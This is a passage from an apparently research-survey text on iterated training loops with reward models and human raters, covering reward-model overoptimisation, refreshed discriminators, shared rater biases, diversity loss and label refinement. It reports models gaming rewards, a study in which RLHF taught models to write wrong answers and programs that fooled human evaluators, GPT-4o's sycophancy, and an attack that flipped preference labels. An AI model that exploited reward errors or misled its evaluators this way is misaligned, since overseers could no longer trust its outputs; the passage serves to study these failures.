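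Here α reflects how quickly quality improves early on, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), and the entire gain is lost at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the entire gain is lost at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it also worked at 60,000.

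Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n sampling does for the same improvement. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 10 when n is 60,000. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore not suit the other.

Repeated filtering can also reach the discriminator's weak spots, though more gradually than reinforcement learning does. Suppose developers keep the top tenth of outputs in each round, as ranked by a frozen discriminator, and each generator copies its training set exactly. After three rounds, the generator produces only outputs that the discriminator would have ranked in the top thousandth of G0's. Its KL divergence from G0 is log 1,000, or about 6.9, slightly more than for picking the best of 1,000 outputs.

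Gao and colleagues give two reasons why score and quality diverge. The first is ordinary noise. If a score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, and both follow normal curves with the same spread, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. The second is that training moves the outputs away from those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the rated set, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues think the second reason explains most of the fall in quality.

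Larger reward models and more ratings both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from the training but overoptimised no more than a smaller one. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, so in this experiment it didn't improve quality at a given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's choices.

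### How much a fixed set of ratings can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of more ratings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the quality of responses follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and that M comparisons were collected in advance. The average gain over the starting model then can't exceed

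σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence from the starting model and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a new prompt. The logarithm comes from a simple limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws from a normal curve is only a few standard deviations above the average. If every response is relevant, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million comparisons raise the limit only to 5.4.

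The formula also suggests how far to train. Once K passes the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, the ratings can't support further gain, and more training risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The pattern fitted the results closely, and better than the alternatives they tried.

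All of those ratings were of the starting model's responses, and the theory treats each response's quality as unrelated to any other's. As in the earlier normal-curve examples, a loop can get past the limit only if its generator generalises well enough to write better responses than the ones people rated.

A fixed judge can stay fairly accurate for a while as the generator changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge in advance and used its estimates to train a small language model for 100 steps. Across 25,600 answers, the judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true share of correct answers, even as the model's answers changed. This is encouraging, but the questions had definite answers and the run was short.

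*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated retraining with a fixed filter. It finds that the model improves at first, because filtering removes some of the random error, but eventually converges on whatever the filter treats as correct, including the filter's biases.

### Four rounds with a refreshed reward model

The obvious remedy is to refresh the discriminator, as developers of chat assistants do. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this should help. If k rounds with new reward models each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same throughout, the total gain is

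R(d) = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

The extra term, β · d · log k, is the benefit of refreshing. With k rounds, the formula peaks k times as far from the starting model as it does with one round, and k times as high. Ten rounds would therefore achieve ten times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues say that the formula can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, and leave the assumptions for others to test.

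Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran such a test in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using instructions from AlpacaFarm, a set of tools for simulating human feedback. A gold model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human raters. The generator had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

Each of the four rounds went as follows:

1. The latest generator wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
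2. The gold model chose the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a new reward model on the choices.
4. They trained a generator against it for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning, checking both scores on 2,000 other instructions every 300 steps.

They ran each version of the experiment eight times with different random seeds, except the version that restarted the generator each round and used only the latest choices and reward model, which they ran four times.

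Refreshing the reward model clearly helped. In the first round, the generator's gold score collapsed to below zero once its KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200. In the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive at those distances, whichever way the researchers combined the ratings. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score also narrowed with each round.

Training the reward model on raters' choices from all rounds gave the best results, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the latest 1,000 choices did less well, as did using a sample of 1,000 drawn from all rounds, although the sample did slightly better of the two. This suggests that the full set did best mainly because it was up to four times as large, rather than because older choices contain information that newer ones lack. All three options require collecting the same choices,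 so discarding the older ones saves only some computing time.

Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old ratings. They averaged the models' scores, averaged their parameters, or took the lowest score. With the small reward models, averaging did about as well as using the latest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked much better, and by the fourth round nearly matched training on all the ratings.

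Each generator's starting point made a large difference. Restarting from the original model every round was the safest option. When the researchers continued from the previous generator, it overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover, with an average gold score that didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Its outputs had become less varied, which gave reinforcement learning little variation to learn from. Starting from a blend of the previous generator and that generator's own starting point gave steady improvement, but didn't fix runs that had already overoptimised badly.

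These results help to explain why the gains don't add up as the formula predicts. The prediction holds only if each generator continues from the previous one, so that the distances add together, and α and β stay the same. In this experiment, continuing damaged the generator. Restarting avoided the damage, but every round then began from the same generator, and a better reward model could only improve the result within the range reachable from that starting point. Improvement had begun to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four with every method the researchers tried.

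When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores instead of the averages, the reward model's scores diverged again from the gold model's at high KL divergences, even in later rounds. A reward model with acceptable average scores can therefore still make errors on the unusual outputs that further training would push the generator toward.

These results come from very small models and few ratings. A thousand choices is fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to learn much, so a well-funded loop might level off later. On the other hand, human raters tire and change their minds, while the gold model's ratings were consistent.

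### Refreshing more often

A discriminator can also go out of date within a single round. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) updates the discriminator while the generator is training. The discriminator compares pairs of the generator's latest outputs, and the generator learns from those comparisons. At intervals, a trusted rater judges a few pairs, often the ones where the discriminator's two scores were closest. The discriminator learns only from these trusted judgements.

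This setup closely resembles the loop in the first section, where a few ratings have to cover many outputs. In four of the tasks, the discriminator labelled 16 or 32 pairs for every new trusted judgement. One task was to write a short text with as many different nouns as possible, so a program could calculate the true score by counting them. With the same number of trusted judgements, the method reached the maximum score on that task sooner than training the generator on those judgements alone did. On two other tasks, it reached higher scores. Singhal and colleagues found that new judgements were crucial for keeping the discriminator accurate on new outputs.

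Collecting more ratings at the start can partly make up for not refreshing the discriminator. In a separate test with 50,000 judgements collected in advance, using a frozen discriminator to label the generator's new outputs led to an average score of 33.2 on the noun task, compared with 12 when training directly on the judgements.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind updated both the generator and its reward model after every 64 choices, for roughly 300 updates compared with the four rounds in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. The generator had 9 billion parameters, and a separate, larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the raters. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what ordinary training achieved with 200,000 choices about the original model's outputs. The method also directs the choices towards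 pairs where the reward model is uncertain, so the gain doesn't come from frequent updating alone. Asghari and colleagues project that the advantage would reach a factor of 1,000 with a million choices, but this goes well beyond their data.

They also report that earlier methods of this kind improve for a while and then "tank". They prevented this by slightly raising the reward for every response used in training. This fix doesn't change the reward model, so the collapse was probably caused more by unstable training of the generator than by an out-of-date discriminator. An accurate discriminator may be necessary for a long loop, but it isn't enough on its own.

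### Learning from examples instead of ratings

Some researchers update the discriminator without collecting new ratings. *Fake it till You Make it* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called GAN-RM, which starts with 500 target pictures from JourneyDB, the collection of images that Midjourney users chose to enlarge. In each round, the discriminator learns to distinguish these pictures from the current generator's outputs. It then scores ten new pictures for each prompt, and the generator trains on the best ones, or on pairs of the best and the worst. As the generator improves, the discriminator has to learn subtler differences.

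On automatic measures of image quality, a generator trained with GAN-RM did about as well as one trained on a million human preference labels, and sometimes better. But once the generated pictures are indistinguishable from the 500 targets, the score can't guide further improvement, as in an ordinary GAN. The discriminator also learns from some of the pictures it scores highest as though they were partly genuine, which could reinforce its mistakes.

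*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) tests a similar idea with text and shows one error that retraining the discriminator can remove. The researchers trained a simple discriminator, using eight text features, to separate human answers from a language model's. When they froze the discriminator, the model learned to write longer answers, and the average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens. When they kept retraining it on the model's latest answers, the discriminator stopped rewarding excessive length. How much overall quality improved depended on the features, since a discriminator can't correct faults that its features don't measure.

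### When retraining makes the discriminator worse

Refreshing the discriminator also carries risks. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the generator determines what the discriminator learns next, because the new ratings are of the generator's own outputs. Ordinary training doesn't account for this influence. If the generator concentrates on outputs that the discriminator overrates, the next set of ratings may contain little else, and retraining can strengthen the original error.

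In small experiments, Gauthier and colleagues found that honest ratings of bad outputs were particularly likely to do this when the reward model was too simple to represent what people want. Such a model can't be right about everything, and what it gets right depends on which outputs it is trained on. The researchers propose adding a penalty to the generator's training that accounts for how each output would later shift the reward model. They report that the penalty prevented the problem in simulations and with a language model of about 1 billion parameters. It hasn't been tested over a long series of rounds with human raters.

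How developers carry out the updates also matters. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), simple continuous updating drove a reward model's accuracy towards chance, and the generator ended up worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. Balancing the updates stabilized the reward model and, for another small model, raised the average score across five mathematics tests from 15.4 to 16.7.

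New comparisons can also miss a fault that has already spread. If every output has the fault, choosing between two of them gives the discriminator no evidence against it. In a five-round test of iterated feedback, *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that a bias kept growing in the second and third rounds and was largely suppressed only in the fifth, when response quality was also improving more slowly.

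## Whether human ratings track quality as outputs improve

A discriminator that predicted every human verdict correctly would still reproduce the raters' mistakes. The harm from those mistakes depends mainly on whether raters err at random or in the same direction.

### Random errors and shared biases

Suppose raters accept 90% of good stories and 10% of bad ones, and only 1% of G0's stories are good. If each generator copies its training set exactly, more than 99% of stories are good after five rounds. If tired raters decide half of their verdicts by coin flip, the acceptance rates become 70% and 30%, and reaching the same level takes 11 rounds. Random error slows this loop, but the share of good stories still approaches 100%.

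A bias that raters share can change where repeated training on approved outputs ends up. Suppose raters accept 55% of strong stories, 5% of ordinary weak stories, and 60% of weak stories with a striking first line. Suppose also that 10% of G0's stories are strong, 89% are ordinary weak stories, and 1% are weak stories with a striking first line.

| Generator | Strong stories | Weak stories with a striking first line | Average acceptance |
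|---|---|---|---|
| G0 | 10% | 1% | 10.6% |
| G3 | 88% | 11% | 55.3% |
| G10 | 81% | 19% | 56.0% |
| G30 | 42% | 58% | 57.9% |
| G50 | 11% | 89% | 59.4% |

The early rounds look like a success because they remove the ordinary weak stories. After that, strong stories become less common while the acceptance rate keeps rising slowly, so developers who watched only that rate would think the generator was still improving.

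Hiring more raters reduces random error but can make a shared bias worse. If five of these raters judge each story independently and the majority decides, they accept only 0.1% of ordinary weak stories. But they also accept 68% of the weak stories with striking first lines, compared with 59% of the strong ones. This gap is wider than with a single rater, and the weak stories with striking first lines outnumber the strong ones after 17 rounds instead of 27.

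### Wrong answers that people approve

Raters may catch obvious faults and miss the subtler ones that remain in later rounds. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder to spot, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

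For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on judgements that people made, with no time limit, about similar arguments. The other was trained on users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chat models. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This imitated the people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program.

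Other people then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per judgement. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. All earned more for correct judgements.

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the first reward model, 9.4 with the second and 14.3 for the programs. The table shows the evaluators' overall error rate and the share of wrong outputs they approved, before and after training. The share of wrong outputs approved covers only questions and problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

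| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Their effort hadn't dropped. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

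The outputs had changed in ways that made the evaluators' usual checks less effective. Arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory, and their invented evidence was more believable. The wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them.

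When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The training method therefore worked, and the problem was the reward. Part of that problem may have come from the reward models rather than the people whose judgments they were trained on, but the outputs did fool real people.

Each model went through only one round of training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens over many. The models were also small and the time limits short. Still, new ratings from the same evaluators wouldn't solve the problem. The evaluators would approve about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers to questions, and a discriminator retrained on those ratings would learn to approve them too.

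### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

A shared bias can also get past a large company's checks. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

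The update did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company trusted the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured much the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. The experts applied a different standard, so their doubts were more informative than another favourable rating would have been. OpenAI has since said it will block launches over problems like this even when user tests look good.

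It is unclear how much of the damage came from the thumbs ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't publish a comparison with and without the ratings.

### A preference for familiar text

Raters can share a bias even when they are neither rushed nor flattered. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people systematically favour familiar text, and that this is a central reason chat models lose variety during training. They found the bias in existing sets of human ratings. They point out that even a perfect reward model would preserve it, because the bias is in the ratings themselves.

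According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to prefer responses that a base model (one not trained on preferences) is more likely to produce, even when the responses are equally correct. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove the effect. Equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, though, so part of this preference may reflect real quality.

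Even a weak rater preference compounds over rounds. Suppose two kinds of opening are equally good, G0 writes one twice as often as the other, and raters are 7% more likely to accept a story with the more common one. If each generator exactly reproduces the proportions in its training set, the ratio of common to uncommon openings doubles about every ten rounds, from 2 to 1 at the start to about 16 to 1 after 30 rounds.

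In general, if the acceptance rate of equally good outputs is proportional to p₀(x)^α, then after t rounds

pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x)^(1 + αt)

In the example, α is about 0.1. This is the same sharpening a model can do with its own probabilities, but here people's taste for the familiar causes it.

Zhang and colleagues found that changing the prompt recovers some of the lost variety. For example, a user asks for five jokes about coffee along with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The models they tested could evidently still produce unusual outputs, but a training loop that kept selecting against those outputs could eventually remove them.

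### Careless and hostile choices

Some raters may not be trying to pick good outputs at all. Wei and Zhang model a loop in which a fraction φ of users choose according to a different reward, s(x), while the rest follow the true preference r(x). If users choose from a very large number of outputs, the formula for the next generator implies

Eₜ₊₁[exp(r)] = Eₜ[exp(r)] + (1 − φ) · Varₜ[exp(r)] / Eₜ[exp(r)] + φ · Covₜ[exp(r), exp(s)] / Eₜ[exp(s)]

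Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two groups tend to like the same outputs and negative when one tends to like what the other dislikes. If the second group chooses at random, the covariance is zero and each round's gain shrinks by the fraction φ. Wei and Zhang conclude that the loop still moves towards the true preferences as long as the covariance isn't negative. If it is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed, although by the formula a small enough second group won't stop it immediately.

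Suppose 80% of users favour good stories over bad ones by 9 to 1, and the other 20% favour bad ones by the same ratio. If users pick from a very large set of stories and each new model is trained on their picks, the share of good stories levels off at 87.5%, because the minority can always find a bad one, however rare bad stories become. If users pick from only four stories, the minority often sees no bad ones, and the share of good stories eventually approaches 100%.

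An accept/reject filter is similarly robust. If each group accepts 90% of the stories it likes and 10% of those it dislikes, the combined acceptance rates are 74% for good stories and 26% for bad ones. The hostile raters slow the loop but can't stop it, because they can only accept bad stories that they receive.

Wei and Zhang tested what happens when an attacker tampers with users' preferences, using small images in ten classes. Their simulated users liked airplanes best and trucks least. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, and half of them went into the next training set. Without an attack, the share of airplanes grew. When an attacker reversed a carefully selected 20% of the preference labels, the model came to produce mostly horses, ships and trucks, the three classes that users liked least.

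Reversing a random 20% of the labels did less damage, but the results were erratic. The average reward rose slightly at first and then fluctuated, and separate runs ended very differently. This may be because the researchers trained a reward model on the altered labels, which could turn a random set of mistakes into a consistent bias. The formula's reassuring result for random choices holds only if the mistakes are new and unrelated each time.

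Adding real photographs moved the class shares back towards those of the original data, but not towards what users preferred. Removing unusual choices may also remove some that express the real tastes of a minority. Someone checking for blurred or broken pictures could easily have missed the attacks, because image quality didn't fall much.

### Tastes that follow the outputs

So far, each rater's standard has stayed the same. Wei and colleagues describe taste as a list of numbers, w, and the features of an output as another list, φ(x), unrelated to the fraction φ above. The reward is high when the two lists point in the same direction. After each round, taste moves a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new generator's outputs:

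wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) · wₜ + β · (average of φ(x) over the new generator's outputs)

Training on approved outputs moves a generator's outputs towards users' taste, but users also come to prefer what they are used to seeing. Ratings can therefore rise even if the generator stops changing.

In the example with two kinds of opening, the common opening led by about 16 to 1 after 30 rounds when raters' tastes stayed fixed. If raters instead favour whichever opening the latest generator writes more often, and their preference grows with that opening's lead, the ratio reaches about 180,000 to 1.

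Without reference data, an output with a large enough initial advantage can eventually displace all others. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data in every training set, repeated training converges to the same result wherever it starts. But their proof requires more than 99.7% of the training data to be reference data when users are moderately selective.

In practice, less real data may be enough. In a 20-round image experiment with much more selective simulated users, using 90% real photographs kept the ten classes close to their original shares. With no real photographs, airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% of the outputs when users initially preferred airplanes, and cats came to dominate when users initially preferred cats.

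These results provide little evidence about the effect of changing tastes. With β set to 0.01, the users' taste could move at most 18% of the way towards the outputs in 20 rounds, and fixed tastes would probably have produced the same winners. Wei and colleagues also varied β and found that the takeovers looked much the same. They cite evidence that biased writing assistants can shift people's opinions, but nobody seems to have measured how much raters' standards drift over a long series of generators. Developers could check for drift by mixing some of G0's outputs into each round and seeing whether the ratings of those outputs change.

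### Critiques that help raters notice faults

Raters may make fewer mistakes with better help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to point out faults in summaries. People then looked for faults either alone or after seeing eight of the model's critiques. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more faults without taking much longer.

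The most relevant test used summaries that people had written to mislead, each with a fault meant to be hard to find. Raters found the intended fault 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques to help them. They didn't seem to be simply accepting bad critiques, because the summaries' writers judged about the same share of the raters' own critiques valid whether the raters worked alone (73%) or with help (71%).

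Helping the raters also lowered their average score for model-written summaries, from 5.6 to 4.9 on a scale of 1 to 7. If successive models were trained on approved outputs, these lower scores would leave more room to distinguish between outputs after unaided raters had started to approve nearly everything.

It is less certain that critiques can keep up with better generators. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. However, the models could often identify a poor answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it, and this gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models. Raters who rely on such critiques may therefore miss faults that the model could have flagged.

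Later work extended the idea to programming. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report that people preferred a trained model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving code with naturally occurring errors. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. But it sometimes invented bugs, which could lead raters to reject good code. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer.

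*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) adds another level, critiques of critiques. On a set of Chinese school mathematics problems, a small model answered 46.1% correctly. People did worse when they answered the problems themselves, but reached 53.1% when they critiqued the model's answers and 56.3% when they critiqued critiques. This supports the argument in *Llama 2* that people can judge better than they can write, though they were still wrong on more than four problems in ten.

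More recent tests cover scientific papers, which are harder to judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The best human reviewer's comments were correct 92.3% of the time on average. Three AI reviewers' comments were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often, but raised more significant issues.

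When raters all read the same critique, it may replace their separate errors with one shared error. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique could have helped the four people judge the paper more accurately, or it could have pulled them towards the same opinion. Four scores are too few to tell which, but if the critic is wrong, adding more raters who read the same critique won't average out the mistake.

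Critics need to be tested on the errors that training produces. Wen and colleagues note that most researchers working on ways to assist evaluators haven't tested their methods on subtle, misleading errors, although Saunders and colleagues did. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than guessing on their own model.

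### Using comparisons to repair the training examples

Developers can also change what they do with unreliable verdicts. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, start with examples written by people, some of them wrong, and use comparisons to decide which ones to replace. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the training examples into two halves and train a model on each.
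2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the half it didn't see.
3. Ask a rater to choose between the existing answer and the new one.
4. Replace the existing answer where the rater prefers the new one, up to a limit (usually 15% of the examples per round).
5. Train a new model from scratch on the revised set.

Splitting the examples stops a model from repeating a mistake it has memorised. The model can then improve on the existing answer, because models trained on flawed examples were often more accurate than the examples.

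Raters only have to be right more often than wrong for the training set to improve. Suppose they compare an existing answer with a new one 1,000 times, exactly one answer in each pair is correct, and the existing answer is correct in half the pairs. If raters choose correctly 60% of the time and every preferred answer goes into the training set, the number of correct answers rises from 500 to 600. If a shared bias makes them right only 40% of the time, it falls to 400. The method therefore tolerates plenty of random error but would fail on questions where wrong answers are reliably more convincing.

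Ye and colleagues compared this method with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They used small language models as unreliable supervisors to supply both the starting examples and the comparisons. In four tests covering mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following, direct preference optimisation improved the model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. Refining the examples worked better in all four tests.

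Their explanation is that when the comparisons are unreliable, direct preference optimisation overoptimises without a strong KL penalty, but with one, the model can't change enough to unlearn mistakes from its original examples. Retraining from scratch on better examples allows larger changes. Performance declined when examples were replaced without using the comparisons, so these still mattered.

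A smaller test used real people under time pressure. They had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. When asked to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method, one worker described an unmapped woodland. Another worker chose to replace that answer with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds, refinement improved the model more than direct preference optimisation did, as judged by GPT-4o.

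People chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round. Ye and colleagues suggest that the new answers may no longer have been consistently better, or may have become too complex to judge quickly. They also acknowledge that the answers to these instructions were fairly easy to compare even under time pressure, so the human test doesn't cover the harder case that Wen and colleagues studied, where people approved most of the wrong answers.

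## Whether older outputs, real data or varied raters preserve diversity

Even raters who judge every output correctly can reduce a generator's variety, because they judge outputs one at a time. Developers can try to prevent this by keeping older outputs in the training set, mixing in real data, or having raters with different preferences select the outputs. Each remedy has a drawback, usually that quality improves more slowly or by less.

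### Keeping the accepted outputs of every round

Suppose each round adds a batch of accepted outputs of the same size, and each generator trains on all the batches so far. The newest batch makes up half of G2's training set, a third of G3's and a tenth of G10's. If Aₜ is the distribution of the outputs accepted from generator t, then

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + (Aₜ − pₜ) / (t + 1)

so the mix moves only 1/(t + 1) of the way to the newly accepted distribution. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which G0's stories are 90% poor, 9% good and 1% excellent.

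| Generator | Excellent, replacement | Excellent, accumulation | Poor, replacement | Poor, accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| G2 | 20.5% | 13.4% | 22.7% | 42.6% |
| G3 | 37.5% | 19.4% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| G5 | 67.7% | 28.2% | 0.1% | 21.8% |

With accumulation, the loop needs about 55 rounds to make 67.7% of stories excellent, and about 3% are still poor at that point.

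Accumulation also slows the loss of variety. When raters accepted 55% of comedies and 50% of tragedies, ten rounds of replacement turned an even split into 2.6 comedies to 1 tragedy. Ten rounds of accumulation give only 1.3 to 1, and reaching 2.6 to 1 takes nearly 14,000 rounds. For a small preference like this one, t rounds of accumulation have about the same effect as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t rounds of replacement, so ten rounds of accumulation are equivalent to about 2.9 rounds of replacement.

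A developer could therefore get a similar result by using replacement and stopping after three rounds. In the story example, G10 under accumulation is 41% excellent and 12% poor, while G3 under replacement is 38% excellent and 5% poor. Accumulation helps mainly because real generators don't copy their training sets exactly. A larger training set is less likely to miss rare outputs by chance, and older batches may contain things the latest one lacks, such as the rhymes Meta recovered by returning to earlier samples for Llama 2.

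### Whether accumulation prevents collapse

In 2024, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that accumulating real and generated data avoids the collapse seen when each model trains only on its predecessor's outputs. Their argument concerned training loops in which humans did not select the outputs.

The effect is easy to calculate for the simple next-word model that Bakshi and Chakraborty analyse. Suppose G0 has an expected squared error of R₀ in its probabilities. With replacement and equal batches, every early round adds roughly another R₀. With accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/(t + 1) of the training set, so its sampling error adds about R₀/(t + 1)². The total then approaches

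R₀ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = R₀ · π²/6

or about 1.64 times the starting error when batches are large. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove a looser limit of about 2.6 times for any batch size, compared with n times under replacement with n samples a round.

Whether this counts as preventing collapse depends on the definition. If collapse means that errors build up until little of the original distribution remains, accumulation prevents it in this model. Bakshi and Chakraborty use the word for any lasting rise above G0's error, and they prove that accumulation with steadily growing batches still ends with a higher error than G0's. They also trained a small GPT-2 model on film plots from Wikipedia. It collapsed when each generation trained only on the latest generated plots, but got only slightly worse with accumulation.

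Ferbach and colleagues consider the opposite case, where unlimited samples eliminate sampling error. They prove that if each new model trains on outputs from all previous models in fixed relative proportions, with no selection, the models soon stop changing, so accumulation preserves the early models' errors.

None of these results covers raters who keep favouring the same kind of output. With such raters, accumulating data only delays the loss of variety, as Qiao and colleagues proved for samples chosen by closeness to a single target.

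### Reusing the original real data

Developers can instead include the original human-made examples in every training set. As before, λ is the ratio of curated outputs to reference data or, in a loop without selection, the ratio of generated data to real data.

*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* gives a condition under which an unselected loop stays near the best model that its design allows:

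λ · (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between that best model and the real data. L measures how strongly the fit around the best model depends on the exact data, and α measures how sharply the fit worsens as a model moves away from the best one. If the best model matches the real data perfectly, ε is zero and λ must be below 1/2, so generated data must make up less than a third of the training set. If Lε/α is 0.5, generated data must make up less than a quarter.

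Real data helps because it reduces the model's earlier errors in every round. When ε is zero, a small error from the last generation enters the next training set with a weight of only λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 1/4, that weight is one-fifth, so the error shrinks quickly. This suggests that λ could be much larger than 1/2, and Ferbach and colleagues prove that it can, replacing the condition with λ < α/(2Lε), provided that Lε is less than α. If Lε/α is 0.1, for example, generated data can make up to five-sixths of the training set instead of 31%.

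Both results assume unlimited samples and a G0 that is already close to the best model. With finite samples, the original paper proves only that later models stay near the best one with high probability. In its experiments, every training set contained all the real images plus a chosen proportion of generated ones. One type of image model remained stable on CIFAR-10 even at λ = 1, but on small images of faces it was stable only when λ was below about 0.5. Every model trained only on generated images got steadily worse.

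These experiments reused the same real images each time, so a loop can remain stable without new human work. But the resulting model is about as good as G0. To get a better one, developers have to add selection or new information.

### Combining real data with selection

Selection changes the mix of outputs the loop converges to, because part of each training set now favours what raters like, while the rest always resembles the reference data. Every kind of output keeps at least 1/(1 + λ) of its original share, however much raters dislike it. For example, suppose λ = 1/2 and G0 writes one sea ghost story in every 1,000 stories. Later models will still write at least one in every 1,500, if each model copies its training set exactly.

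The same rule also preserves poor stories. The next table shows the final result for the story example if the reference data matches G0's stories and the rest of the training set is accepted stories.

| λ | Reference share of training set | Poor | Good | Excellent | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 67% | 67% | 13% | 20% | 31% |
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 10% | 39% | 46% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 5% | 70% | 68% |
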